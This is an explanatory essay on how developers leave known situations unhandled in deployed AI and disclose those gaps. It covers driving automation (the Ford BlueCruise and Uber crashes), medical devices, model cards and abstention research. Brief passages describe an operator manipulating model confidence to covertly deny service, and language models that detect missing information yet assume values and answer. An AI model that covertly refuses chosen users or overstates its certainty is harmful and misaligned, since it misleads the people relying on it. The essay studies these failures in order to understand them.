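# Deliberately unhandled situations in deployed AI and how they are disclosed

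## What it means to leave a situation unhandled on purpose

Deployed AI systems work in some situations and not in others, and developers usually know some of these limits before release. A car maker sells a feature that steers and brakes on certain motorways in daylight but is no use in a snowstorm. A company sells software that reads scans of adults but has no data on children. A research group publishes a language model with a note that nobody should rely on it for facts. In each case the developer chose not to handle a situation, perhaps because doing so would have cost too much, set off too many false alarms, or needed data that nobody has. Drivers will still encounter snowstorms, and what happens then depends on what the car does and what the driver knew beforehand.

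A *deliberate gap* is a situation that the developer knows the system does not handle and has chosen to leave that way at release. A system handles a situation when its developer has evidence that it performs acceptably there and will stand behind that claim, so getting through a bad situation by luck does not count.

A bug is a deliberate gap if the developer knows about it at release and chooses to leave it, even temporarily. For example, engineers might find a bug a week before launch and ship anyway, planning to fix it in the spring. The gap is not deliberate if nobody knows about the bug, or if the bug is discovered after release and the developer is already fixing it, because nobody decided to leave it.

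Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from a situation left unhandled on purpose. A workable test is whether somebody could recognise the situation without first seeing the error. Suppose software that reads scans misses four tumours in a hundred, and its developer has measured and published that rate. The missed tumours are not an unhandled situation, because nobody could have described those scans in advance except as the ones the software gets wrong. But if the developer knows that the misses cluster in scans from one old make of machine, scans from that make are a situation it can name.

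Developers also forbid some tasks that the system could do well, such as writing fraudulent emails. Such a ban is a policy rather than a gap, because the worry is that the system will succeed at the task, not that it will fail.

### Three names for the supported region

Developers describe the conditions under which a system should work but seldom list the situations it doesn't handle, so readers have to infer the gaps from that description. The term for the intended conditions differs between cars, medical devices and general AI models.

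In driving automation, the *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of operating conditions for which the maker designed a feature, including weather, place, time of day, traffic and the state of the road. This definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, the engineering association behind the scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere a person could drive). One of the document's examples is a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction.

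These limits generally follow what the technology can do, but SAE International adds in a footnote that a manufacturer may also set them for business reasons, such as revenue potential. The feature may therefore work on some roads outside the ODD. If the manufacturer has tested it on such a road and it works, excluding that road is a commercial restriction, closer to a forbidden use than to a gap. An outsider cannot tell from the ODD whether a limit is technical or commercial.

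A medical device's label states its *indications for use*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes from the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose. DiMe's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use*, written for makers of digital health products, explains that the indications name the disease or condition and the patient population. Under the FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991), valid scientific evidence must have shown that the device gives clinically significant results, without unreasonable risk, in a significant portion of that population.

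For general AI models, situations left unhandled on purpose can be disclosed in a model card, a record of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with one. The card describes the uses the developers envisioned and has an entry for *out-of-scope uses*, inspired by warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

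These regions are limited in different ways. An ODD is limited by the system's design, indications by the available evidence, and an intended use by what the developers imagined people might do with the model. Outside these limits there may be situations in which the system fails, situations nobody has studied, and situations nobody thought of. A situation the developer never thought of cannot be a deliberate gap, even if the outcome is bad.

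Out-of-scope entries also mix uses a model can't handle with uses its developers don't want. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a study of published model cards, found two reasons for these entries: the developers had not designed the model for the situation, or they considered the stakes too high for AI. A template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still asks for unsupported applications and potential misuse under one heading. A reader of such an entry may be unable to tell whether the model would do the task badly or the developers simply don't want it used that way. Some entries fit neither category. According to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, the card for Falcon-180B, an open language model, places production use without adequate risk assessment out of scope. This is a condition on how a company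 behaves, not a situation the model can't handle.

### Enforced, stated and unstated gaps

The *developer* builds the system and decides what to leave out. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts the system to use, such as a hospital, a fleet operator or a software company. The *user* is the person who operates it, such as a clinician, a driver or a programmer. An *overseer*, such as a regulator, an accident investigator or a court, checks from outside.

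The roles differ across fields. Someone who buys a car for private use has no deployer between them and the manufacturer. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer. The Act calls a developer a "provider" and also applies that term to a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. Such a company reads the model developer's documents about gaps and must also write its own.

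An *enforced gap* is a deliberate gap that the system itself stays out of by not starting, not continuing or not answering. Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz feature that let drivers do other things in slow freeway traffic, had an enforced gap because it worked only on roads that Mercedes had approved beforehand (Fortune, 2024). A 2025 draft of California's rules for self-driving vehicles would make enforcement a condition of deployment by requiring manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot operate autonomously outside the operational design domain (ODD) they have disclosed (California DMV, 2025).

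A *stated gap* is documented, but the system does not prevent people from using it in that situation. The 100-token minimum is a stated gap if the model still labels a 20-token text. An *unstated gap* is neither enforced by the system nor documented where deployers or users would find it. An unenforced gap is therefore still unstated if the developer recorded it only in an engineering file that drivers will never open.

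A single product can combine these kinds of gap. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a driver-assistance system whose hands-free mode works only on certain mapped roads, which is an enforced gap. The system's cruise control, by design, does not respond to stationary objects at 62 mph and above, although the system keeps running at those speeds.

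### Four hard cases

When California approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2023, the California DMV permit excluded heavy rain, along with heavy fog, flooded roads and construction zones. Mercedes knew of the limit and released the feature with it. It is less clear whether the limit on heavy rain is enforced. The system can look up an unapproved road on a map, but it has to sense rain. A sensor in the wheel arch detects wetness on the road, which is good but imperfect evidence of rain, and "heavy" is a matter of degree. SAE International acknowledges that weather can change quickly during a trip, and leaves it to the automated system to determine when the change calls for *fallback*, meaning that a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. In practice, the limit therefore depends on where the engineers set a threshold. The public wording is also imprecise. A California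 DMV table of approved operational design domains (ODDs) from March 2024 lists floods, smoke, dust, fog and snowstorms as exclusions for Mercedes, but does not name heavy rain.

Suppose a developer knows that a language model's training text contains very little Welsh, decides against gathering more, and releases the model. It answers in Welsh, but worse than in English, and there is no point at which it visibly fails. How its mistakes are classified depends on what the developer claims. If the developer has tested Welsh, publishes the lower score and supports the language at that level, the mistakes are ordinary error. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to break results down by group and condition, which would show readers such a score. If the card puts Welsh out of scope, Welsh is a stated gap. If the developer knows that the model does badly in Welsh and doesn't disclose it, Welsh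 is an unstated gap. The same model can fall under any of these three headings because the categories describe what a developer decided and disclosed.

The clearest of the four cases is a defect that engineers find before release and accept. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) calls such a defect in medical software an "unresolved anomaly", meaning one that remains because the company judged it appropriate not to fix it. The FDA asks for a list giving each anomaly's description, how the company discovered it, its root cause where possible, its effect on safety and effectiveness, and the risk-based reason for leaving it. An anomaly is a gap only if there is an identifiable situation that the software mishandles, as when a monitor misreads the pulse whenever two alarms sound together. A misspelt menu is therefore not a gap. The list goes to the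 regulator, while companies should tell users about workarounds "where appropriate", so a nurse may not be told about an anomaly that is fully documented for the regulator.

A patient group that nobody tested is an awkward case. If a device was never tested in pregnant women, the maker does not know whether it works for them. Handling a situation takes evidence, so the gap is deliberate if the maker knew the evidence was missing and released the device anyway. The FDA labelling memo takes a similar approach. The label must identify the people for whom the device is indicated, and its precautions must state that safety and effectiveness in the untested group "have not been established".

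An untested situation counts as known only if the developer had that particular situation in mind, because the list of untested situations is endless. But this standard rewards developers for not looking, since one that studies its product carefully will end up with a longer list of deliberate gaps than a careless one.

Some sound disclosure rules also leave readers unable to tell whether anyone looked for a hazard. The FDA memo tells makers to list only known hazards as contraindications (situations in which nobody should use the device), to leave out theoretical possibilities, and to write "None known" where there are none. This keeps conjecture off the label, but a reader who sees "None known" can't tell whether the maker ran ten studies or none. In cars the problem starts earlier, when engineers write the operational design domain (ODD), the description of the conditions the car is designed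 to operate in. Hawkins points out in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, that engineers use the ODD to decide what to test. If they leave out an important condition, they may never examine it, and the hazard comes as a surprise later.

A developer that had a specific reason to look into a situation and decided not to should probably be treated as having chosen to leave it unhandled. The reason could be a complaint, a rival product's failure, or a large group among the expected patients. Published checklists can help show that the developer made this choice. Hawkins recommends comparing an ODD against public catalogues of driving conditions, none of which guarantees completeness, and a developer that consulted a catalogue but skipped an entry can hardly claim ignorance of it. The AI Act avoids the question of what the developer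 knew or intended. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose "known or foreseeable" circumstances that may lead to risks, which also covers developers that preferred not to find out. An untested situation is just an unknown if the developer had no specific reason to look and no problem was foreseeable.

### What a useful disclosure contains

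A true statement about a gap can still be of no help to the person who runs into it. To be useful, a disclosure has to give:

- the situation
- what the system will do in it
- how a user can recognise that it has arrived
- who must then act

Real disclosures tend to supply some of these. "Not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" gives the situation, which anyone can recognise by counting tokens. It doesn't specify whether the model will return an error or a confident wrong label, or whether the software company or the user should check the length. The FDA's sentence about untested groups names a situation that a clinician can often spot. It can't predict what the device will do, because nobody knows, and the honest course is to state that. The FDA memo sets a higher standard for warnings, which must describe the hazard, the resulting limits on use, and the steps to take if the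 hazard occurs.

*Building Trust* (2024) proposes a "Scope" entry in model cards for known issues that the producer has no intent or ability to resolve. This is nearly the definition of a deliberate gap. Its example is a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections (attackers' instructions inserted into the material a model reads) are out of scope. The entry is candid, and it shows companies building on the model that they must provide any defence themselves. It is of little use to people using the finished product, since the attack may be in a web page or attachment that they never read.

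The AI Act's list for high-risk systems includes limits of performance, risky circumstances and measures for human oversight. It has no separate item for how someone present would notice that a risky circumstance had begun, and it addresses deployers, who would have to pass the information on. It also does not yet fully apply, because the amending regulation of 2026 deferred the high-risk dates, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records.

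Recognition deserves the most suspicion. Hawkins assigns it to the vehicle, and the safety demonstration has to show that the car detects when its operating conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. When a system cannot do that, the disclosure leaves the detection to a person, who may be worse placed to do it. For example, low, bright sunlight can degrade a car's cameras, and the driver can see the sun but not what the cameras are missing.

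## How developers decide what to leave out

A developer that leaves a known situation unhandled usually has one of five reasons: handling it would set off too many false alarms, the situation is too rare to justify the work, the data doesn't exist, the engineering costs too much, or the developer cannot afford the proof that a regulator wants.

Fixing a problem brings less benefit when the problem is rare. A company with one engineering team and two known problems will normally assign the team to the one that hurts more people, which tends to be the more common one. Rare situations also produce few recordings for training and testing, so developers often lack data on them. Data can be missing for other reasons too, such as when nobody has tested a device on children.

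A better sensor might distinguish a stopped car from a road sign, but the maker would have to pay to fit it to every car it sells, including the many that will never approach a stopped car at speed. Even when a system already works, proving it can cost money. For example, a US medical device maker may have to run another study to add a patient group to its label. If it leaves the group out, it saves the cost of the study, but nobody finds out whether the software would have worked for those patients.

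These reasons overlap, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which one led a developer to leave a situation out. Avoiding false alarms is the least obvious of the five, because the system may well detect the hazard but the developer may still program it to do nothing.

### Weighing false alarms against missed hazards

Take a car whose sensors have picked up something ahead. Call p the probability that it is a real hazard, such as a car stopped in the lane. Let C_false be the cost of braking for nothing, and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. If the car brakes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the braking is needless whenever the object is harmless. If the car carries on, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when

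p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and collecting the terms in p turns this into

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a hazard and braking needlessly are equally bad, the car should brake only when a hazard is more likely than not. If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1%. The same rule applies to a hospital alarm that may call a nurse for nothing.

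Even with good sensors, p can be low. In an invented example, a car passes 10,000 harmless roadside objects for every car it finds stopped in its lane. Its system detects 99% of the stopped cars and mistakes 0.1% of the harmless objects for one. Over those 10,000 objects, it brakes needlessly 10 times and correctly 0.99 times on average, so when it reports a stopped car, p is 0.99/10.99, or about 9%. This is low because stopped cars are so rare. If they were a hundred times more common, the same system would be right about nine times in ten.

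Under the rule, a 9% chance of a stopped car justifies braking if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as braking needlessly. Hitting a stopped car at motorway speed is surely more than ten times as bad. There are still two ways a developer can conclude that the car should not brake.

One is to treat needless braking as dangerous in itself. The car behind may not stop in time, and drivers who get jolted often enough may switch the feature off, which loses them the correct brakings as well. This cost is real enough to cause recalls. Justia's *FORD ESCAPE 2024* records one in which a misaligned radar could make cruise control mistake an overhead object for something in the car's path, so that the car slowed or stopped unexpectedly. (The same fault could also weaken the emergency braking, so false alarms were not the only concern.)

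The other way is to rely on the driver. Suppose needless braking costs 1 unit and a crash costs 1,000. If nobody is watching the road, C_miss is 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the car should brake when there is a 9.0% chance of a stopped car ahead. If an attentive driver would avoid 99 of every 100 such crashes unaided, the expected cost of a miss falls to 10 units, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9.1%, and the car should not brake at 9.0%. If the driver would avoid only 90 in 100, C_miss is 100, the threshold is about 1%, and the car should brake.

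Developers can justify opposite designs for the same sensor, with the same error rates, depending on what they believe about the person in the driver's seat. That belief has to remain true while the feature is running, but people may watch the road less carefully when a machine is steering.

The rule also compares only two options. A developer could instead block the feature at speeds where its sensors are unreliable, which would turn the situation into an enforced gap. Customers could then use the feature on fewer journeys.

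### Ford's 65 mph rule

Ford's reasoning about false alarms is on the public record because two of its cars, both 2022 Mustang Mach-Es running its BlueCruise driver-assistance system, were in fatal crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, covers both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

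Ford's BlueCruise combines lane centring, which steers, with adaptive cruise control, which holds the driver's set speed and slows down behind slower vehicles. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when the system fails. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected them.

"Stationary" here means that the sensors have never registered the vehicle as moving, as when a car has broken down before they first detect it. The rule therefore doesn't cover a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford, in view of its sensors. The rule also doesn't apply below 65 mph, although the cruise control still slows only if the sensor data indicate a real hazard.

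Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice because of false alarms. The sensors can mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stationary vehicles, and a car that slows suddenly for no reason, which engineers call phantom braking, endangers the traffic around it. Radar is a large part of the problem. It measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up reflections from fixed structures, and speed doesn't distinguish a stalled car from a bridge support.

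Speed makes this worse, because a faster car has to react from further away. The NTSB calculated that a car at 62 mph must start braking hard at least 146 feet before a stationary vehicle to avoid hitting it. The same calculation gives about 210 feet at 75 mph. Cruise control normally brakes more gently, so it would have to start braking even earlier. Ford said that at long range there is "a greater probability of an incorrect target selection", and that it believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

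This is a sensible account of why a threshold might exist, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 65 mph, or why Ford chose a fixed cut-off instead of requiring stronger evidence at high speed. Under the probability rule, the system should brake at any speed when a detection is almost certainly a stopped car. Above a fixed cut-off, it ignores near-certain detections as well as doubtful ones. Perhaps this equipment hardly ever produces near-certain detections at that range, in which case few are lost, but outsiders can't check this unless Ford publishes its error rates.

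In *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told Ford to produce its internal documents on any design choice that restricts braking by speed or type of hazard. NHTSA asked for the engineering justification for each speed threshold and the alternatives Ford considered. There seems to be no public account of how Ford chose the thresholds.

The exact speed is uncertain. The NTSB puts it at 65 mph and NHTSA's papers list 62 mph, and neither agency explains the difference. The lower figure is almost exactly 100 km/h, so engineers may have set it in metric units, but that is a guess. The difference does not affect the two crashes, since both cars were going faster than 70 mph, but it would matter for a car traveling between 62 and 65 mph.

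That driver could not have settled the question by reading Ford's owner's manual. Its warnings include that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", and it makes the driver responsible for watching the road. But the NTSB found no specific statement in it that the cruise control will not slow for detected stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The 65 mph rule was therefore an unstated gap, and no lockout enforced it. Hands-free mode stays available up to 80 mph, and the version that requires hands on the wheel works up to 113 mph.

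The cruise control slows for stopped vehicles at lower speeds, at least some of the time, so a driver who has seen it do so in town could reasonably have assumed it would do the same on the motorway. The complaints that NHTSA reviewed included a pattern of reports in which the cruise control did not react to a stopped or slow vehicle. Owners often wrote that they had not expected this and had to brake hard themselves, or that the car's separate emergency system stepped in.

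### The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes

On February 24, 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. It was doing about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of it in the centre lane. Neither the Mach-E's driver nor the car itself braked or steered away before it hit the Honda, killing the Honda's driver.

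An attentive driver should have been able to avoid this crash. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another motorist had come up behind the Honda moments earlier and changed lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. According to the NTSB, he looked at the road for about one second of the last five, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less.

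Ford's BlueCruise relies on a camera that tracks the driver's eyes to keep the driver attentive. It issues an alert only after the driver has looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarts the count. Before one crash, the system alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, but it classed him as attentive in the final five seconds.

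It is not known whether the 65 mph rule contributed to the crash. The module that would have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data from it, possibly because the module lost power. The sensors may have detected the Honda as a stationary vehicle, which the cruise control then ignored, as designed. Or the sensors may never have detected the Honda, in which case the rule played no part.

The Philadelphia crash produced better data. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was going north on Interstate 95 at about 72 mph, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis swerved around them and crashed further on. The Mach-E then hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

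The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above the legal limit of 0.08. A picture taken by the car's camera two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators repeated the pose in a similar car, the monitoring system recorded a driver staring at the phone as looking through the windshield.

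Two seconds before the impact, the Ford's sensors were following a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis. They first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact, when the Elantra was less than 50 feet away. Full braking for 0.4 seconds would have reduced the car's speed by less than 10 mph. The 65 mph rule for ignoring such detections probably made little difference in Philadelphia, because the crash was all but certain by the time the sensors registered the stationary vehicle. At the posted limit, the rule would not have applied, and the driver would have had nearly eight seconds of clear view instead of about five.

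Both crashes bear on the assumption that drivers will catch hazards that the cruise control doesn't respond to. They can't show how often drivers fail, because investigators don't study the many cases in which drivers braked in time. But a laboratory study cited by the NTSB gives reason to expect drivers to be bad at this task. In Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), people watched brief clips of road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. The rarity that makes most of a machine's alarms false also makes people slow to notice real hazards, so developers who leave rare hazards to drivers are relying on them where they are least prepared.

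### Why emergency braking did not help

The Mach-E also has automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard when a crash is close and the driver has not reacted enough. It was switched on in both cars but did not brake in either. The 65 mph rule does not explain this, because it applies to the cruise control and not to emergency braking. According to the manual, emergency braking can respond to moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed.

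The emergency braking system needs strong agreement between the radar and the camera that an object is a hazard before it brakes. In Philadelphia the camera found no threat, and the late detection of the Elantra probably came from the radar alone. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle when traveling at high speed in the dark. Unlike the cruise control, the emergency braking would have acted on a clear detection, but it never received one.

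A third feature, forward collision warning, illustrates the threshold rule. A false warning does far less harm than a false emergency stop, so the system needs less certainty to issue a warning. In Philadelphia, the system requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds but did not request braking. The NTSB could not establish whether the warning reached the driver, but it would have come too late anyway.

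The manual gave the full speed range at which emergency braking could detect vehicles, but cautioned that performance can degrade, for example at night with vehicles that show no tail lights. It did not specifically address the system's weakness with stationary vehicles. The NTSB called the information "somewhat conflicting" and found it unclear whether anyone should have expected the system to work in these crashes.

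Outside tests gave Ford little reason to make emergency braking work for stopped cars at higher speeds. When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme tested emergency braking against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and its European counterpart tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in both, and work on stopped cars at 70 mph would not have improved its ratings.

A federal standard with a compliance date of September 2029 for most vehicles will require emergency braking to avoid stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at speeds up to about 90 mph, in darkness as well as daylight. Braking may do a lot of good even when it doesn't prevent the crash. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet away. In one study of crash data, the risk of serious or fatal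 injury was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The standard does not cover cruise control, but the European programme has begun testing whether cruise control slows for a stationary vehicle from speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph), so the testers apparently don't consider a 65 mph cut-off unavoidable.

### What the investigators blamed, and Ford's answer

In both probable causes, the NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond first. It attributed the failure in San Antonio to distraction that stemmed from relying too much on the automation. It attributed the one in Philadelphia to the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably from a phone.

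The agency listed Ford's design among the contributing factors in both crashes. For San Antonio, it cited that the automation, including the emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stationary Honda. For Philadelphia, it cited the car's speed and that Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without the feature that ties cruising speed to the posted limit. The agency did not mention the 65 mph rule in either finding, and it could hardly have shown from the recorder data that the rule caused either crash.

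According to Collision Repair Mag, Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. This can be true without answering the criticism. Ford designed the cruise control to ignore a stopped car at 75 mph, so it meets its specification when it ignores one and has not failed in the engineering sense. The dispute is about Ford's decision to design it that way, which Ford's reply leaves out.

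According to ArcaMax, Ford also said that the functionality of emergency braking and of its speed-limit feature had not been a factor in either crash. This is harder to reconcile with the findings, since the San Antonio finding names emergency braking as a contributor and the Philadelphia finding criticises how Ford integrated its speed control. Ford may have meant that both features worked as built, which is the same argument as before.

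Ford has made one change: from BlueCruise version 1.4, drivers must have emergency braking switched on to use the system. That would not have helped here, since it was on in both cars. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the updated version, reporter David Shepardson wrote. CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* reports that the NTSB also stressed that the problem is not unique to Ford.

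The regulator's own investigation has moved slowly. NHTSA opened it in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025, when it covered an estimated 129,000 Mach-Es, to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage that includes vehicle tests. The agency is examining the system's limits and whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds them, as Ford's design assumes. Shepardson reported that the investigation was continuing when the NTSB announced its findings in March 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed it or ordered a recall since.

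### Uber's test car in Tempe

Six years before the Ford crashes, Uber had also relied on a person to step in when its automation fell short. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo driving itself, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces the crash to both the person in the driver's seat and the company's choices. The car was a prototype, not a product on sale, and the person watching it was an employee.

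Uber's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. She was crossing away from any crosswalk, and the software had no provision for pedestrians who did that. It is unclear whether Uber chose to leave them out or never thought of them. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day, so Uber had good reason to consider this case.

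Uber also deliberately programmed the software to delay braking for one second after it identified an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it worried about false alarms. Ford had faced the same problem and handled it differently. An extra second of data helps the system identify what is ahead more reliably, but leaves less distance to stop. The Volvo approached at 45 mph, which is 66 feet per second.

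Uber's design also ruled out emergency braking once a crash had become unavoidable, even to make the impact less severe. The possibility of false alarms is a weak reason for this, because a false alarm is unlikely once the system has predicted an unavoidable crash, and slowing down first can save a life. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

Preventing the crash then depended on the operator, but the system did not alert her early enough to act. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen it, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for not adequately addressing people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that mostly works.

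Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, it restored both systems for use while its software was driving.

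## What the system does when an unhandled situation arrives

A developer that leaves a situation unhandled still has to decide what the system will do when that situation arises. The system has roughly six options. From most to least protective, it can refuse to start, decline to answer a particular case, hand over to a person, bring itself to a safe stop, wait for a remote helper, or carry on as if nothing had changed. The ranking is loose, since a car that stops in a fast lane may be in more danger than one that drives on slowly. Every option except the last requires the system to detect that something is wrong, and these options differ in how much time remains after detection.

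### Refusing to start

Refusing to start is the easiest behaviour to get right, because nobody depends on the system yet. A driving feature can compare the car's position with a map of approved roads before it switches on. If the check takes ten seconds, the driver keeps driving for those ten seconds. Software that reads scans can check the file for the patient's age and the make of scanner before it analyses the image.

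The check can only cover facts that the system can look up or measure beforehand, and it can fail when its source is wrong or out of date. A mistyped birth date can get a child's scan past an adults-only check, and last year's map doesn't show this week's roadworks. The check also doesn't help if the weather changes during a trip, so a self-driving car needs some other behaviour for that case.

### Declining to answer

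When the problem is limited to a single case, the system can *abstain*, which means giving no answer on that case. For example, eye-screening software may return a photograph as ungradable. The hard part is choosing which cases to abstain on. The delay is rarely a problem, since most scans can wait for a radiologist.

Two numbers describe how well a system does this. Write f(x) for the system's answer to a case x, and let s(x) be 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it abstains. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) sets out the standard definitions:

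coverage = P[s(X) = 1]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1]

Here Y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and with this simple loss, selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

Take an invented set of 1,000 cases. The system gets 2% of the 920 common ones wrong and 30% of the 80 rare ones.

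| What the system does | Cases answered | Expected errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 1,000 | 42.4 | 100% | 4.2% |
| Abstains on all rare cases | 920 | 18.4 | 92% | 2.0% |
| Catches 60% of rare cases | 952 | 28.0 | 95.2% | 2.9% |
| Catches 60% of rare cases, and flags 5% of common ones by mistake | 906 | 27.1 | 90.6% | 3.0% |

The third row is more realistic than the second. Of the 80 rare cases, 32 go undetected, and they cause about a third of the remaining errors. In the last row, 46 of the 94 cases sent to a person didn't need to be, and sending them didn't lower the error rate.

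Whether abstaining is worth it depends on what it costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p is at least c, which means when

p ≤ 1 − c

This is *Chow's rule*, as stated in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no system with c = 0.2. The system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and abstains in between.

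In the invented example, the system is right about 70% of the time on rare cases. If c, the penalty for abstaining, is 0.2, the system should abstain on these cases, which lowers the total penalty from 42.4 to 34.4. If c is 0.4, it should answer them, because abstaining would raise the total to 50.4. A hospital with a radiologist on site could reasonably set c lower than a village clinic without one, even if both use the same software.

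The rule depends on p, but the system has only an estimate of it, and on unfamiliar inputs the estimate is often too high. If the system reports 95% confidence on rare cases that it gets right 70% of the time, it will answer all of them. Rescaling the confidence scores afterwards may not help. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a doctoral thesis on abstention, proves that rescaling cannot correct a bad ranking. If the system is more confident about a scan it will misread than about one it will read correctly, no threshold will reject the first and accept the second.

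Developers can also test directly whether an input looks unfamiliar. One method that Rabanser worked on compares a neural network's internal representation of a new input with those of other examples. Another tests whether the system's accuracy has probably dropped on a batch of users' data, without needing labeled answers. A batch test comes too late to help the cases already in the batch, but it can show a hospital that its new scanner is making the system less accurate.

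### When the system always refuses the same people

Suppose the 80 rare cases all come from one clinic with an old scanner. A system that abstains on every one of them has 92% coverage and 2% selective risk. Both figures look good, but the clinic never gets an answer. The figures would be the same if the rare cases were spread evenly and every clinic had 8% of its scans sent back.

Abstaining can also leave a group worse off among the cases that the system does answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) showed that abstaining more often can widen the accuracy gap between groups while average accuracy improves. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found a similar effect in insurance data. As the model answered fewer cases, its error fell for women, who were the majority, and rose for men. This can happen when the confidence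 measure works badly for the smaller group, because the cases the system still answers for that group then only appear certain.

An operator could also cause such refusals on purpose. Rabanser showed that an operator can lower a model's confidence for chosen users to deny them service under the pretence of uncertainty, while the overall figures stay strong. Outsiders can't tell these refusals from honest ones without a way to check the confidence scores, and Rabanser's thesis proposes one. Publishing coverage and error for each group would at least reveal if a group, such as a clinic, never gets an answer.

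### How well language models decline

A language model accepts any text, so the situations it can't handle include questions about facts it never learned, questions that leave out something essential, and questions with no right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of this kind. In one example, a dog owner states a dose in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining from answering than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models better at solving problems but cut abstention by 24% on average.

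Newer models still have this problem. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information. This is partly because detecting a problem and acting on it are separate steps. Gu and colleagues used an AI judge, checked against human labels, to look for signs of detection in the models' written reasoning. After ordinary reinforcement training on such questions, one open model identified the missing information 77.8% of the time but abstained only 63.6% of the time. When it identified the gap but didn't abstain, it typically wrote that something was missing, assumed a value and answered.

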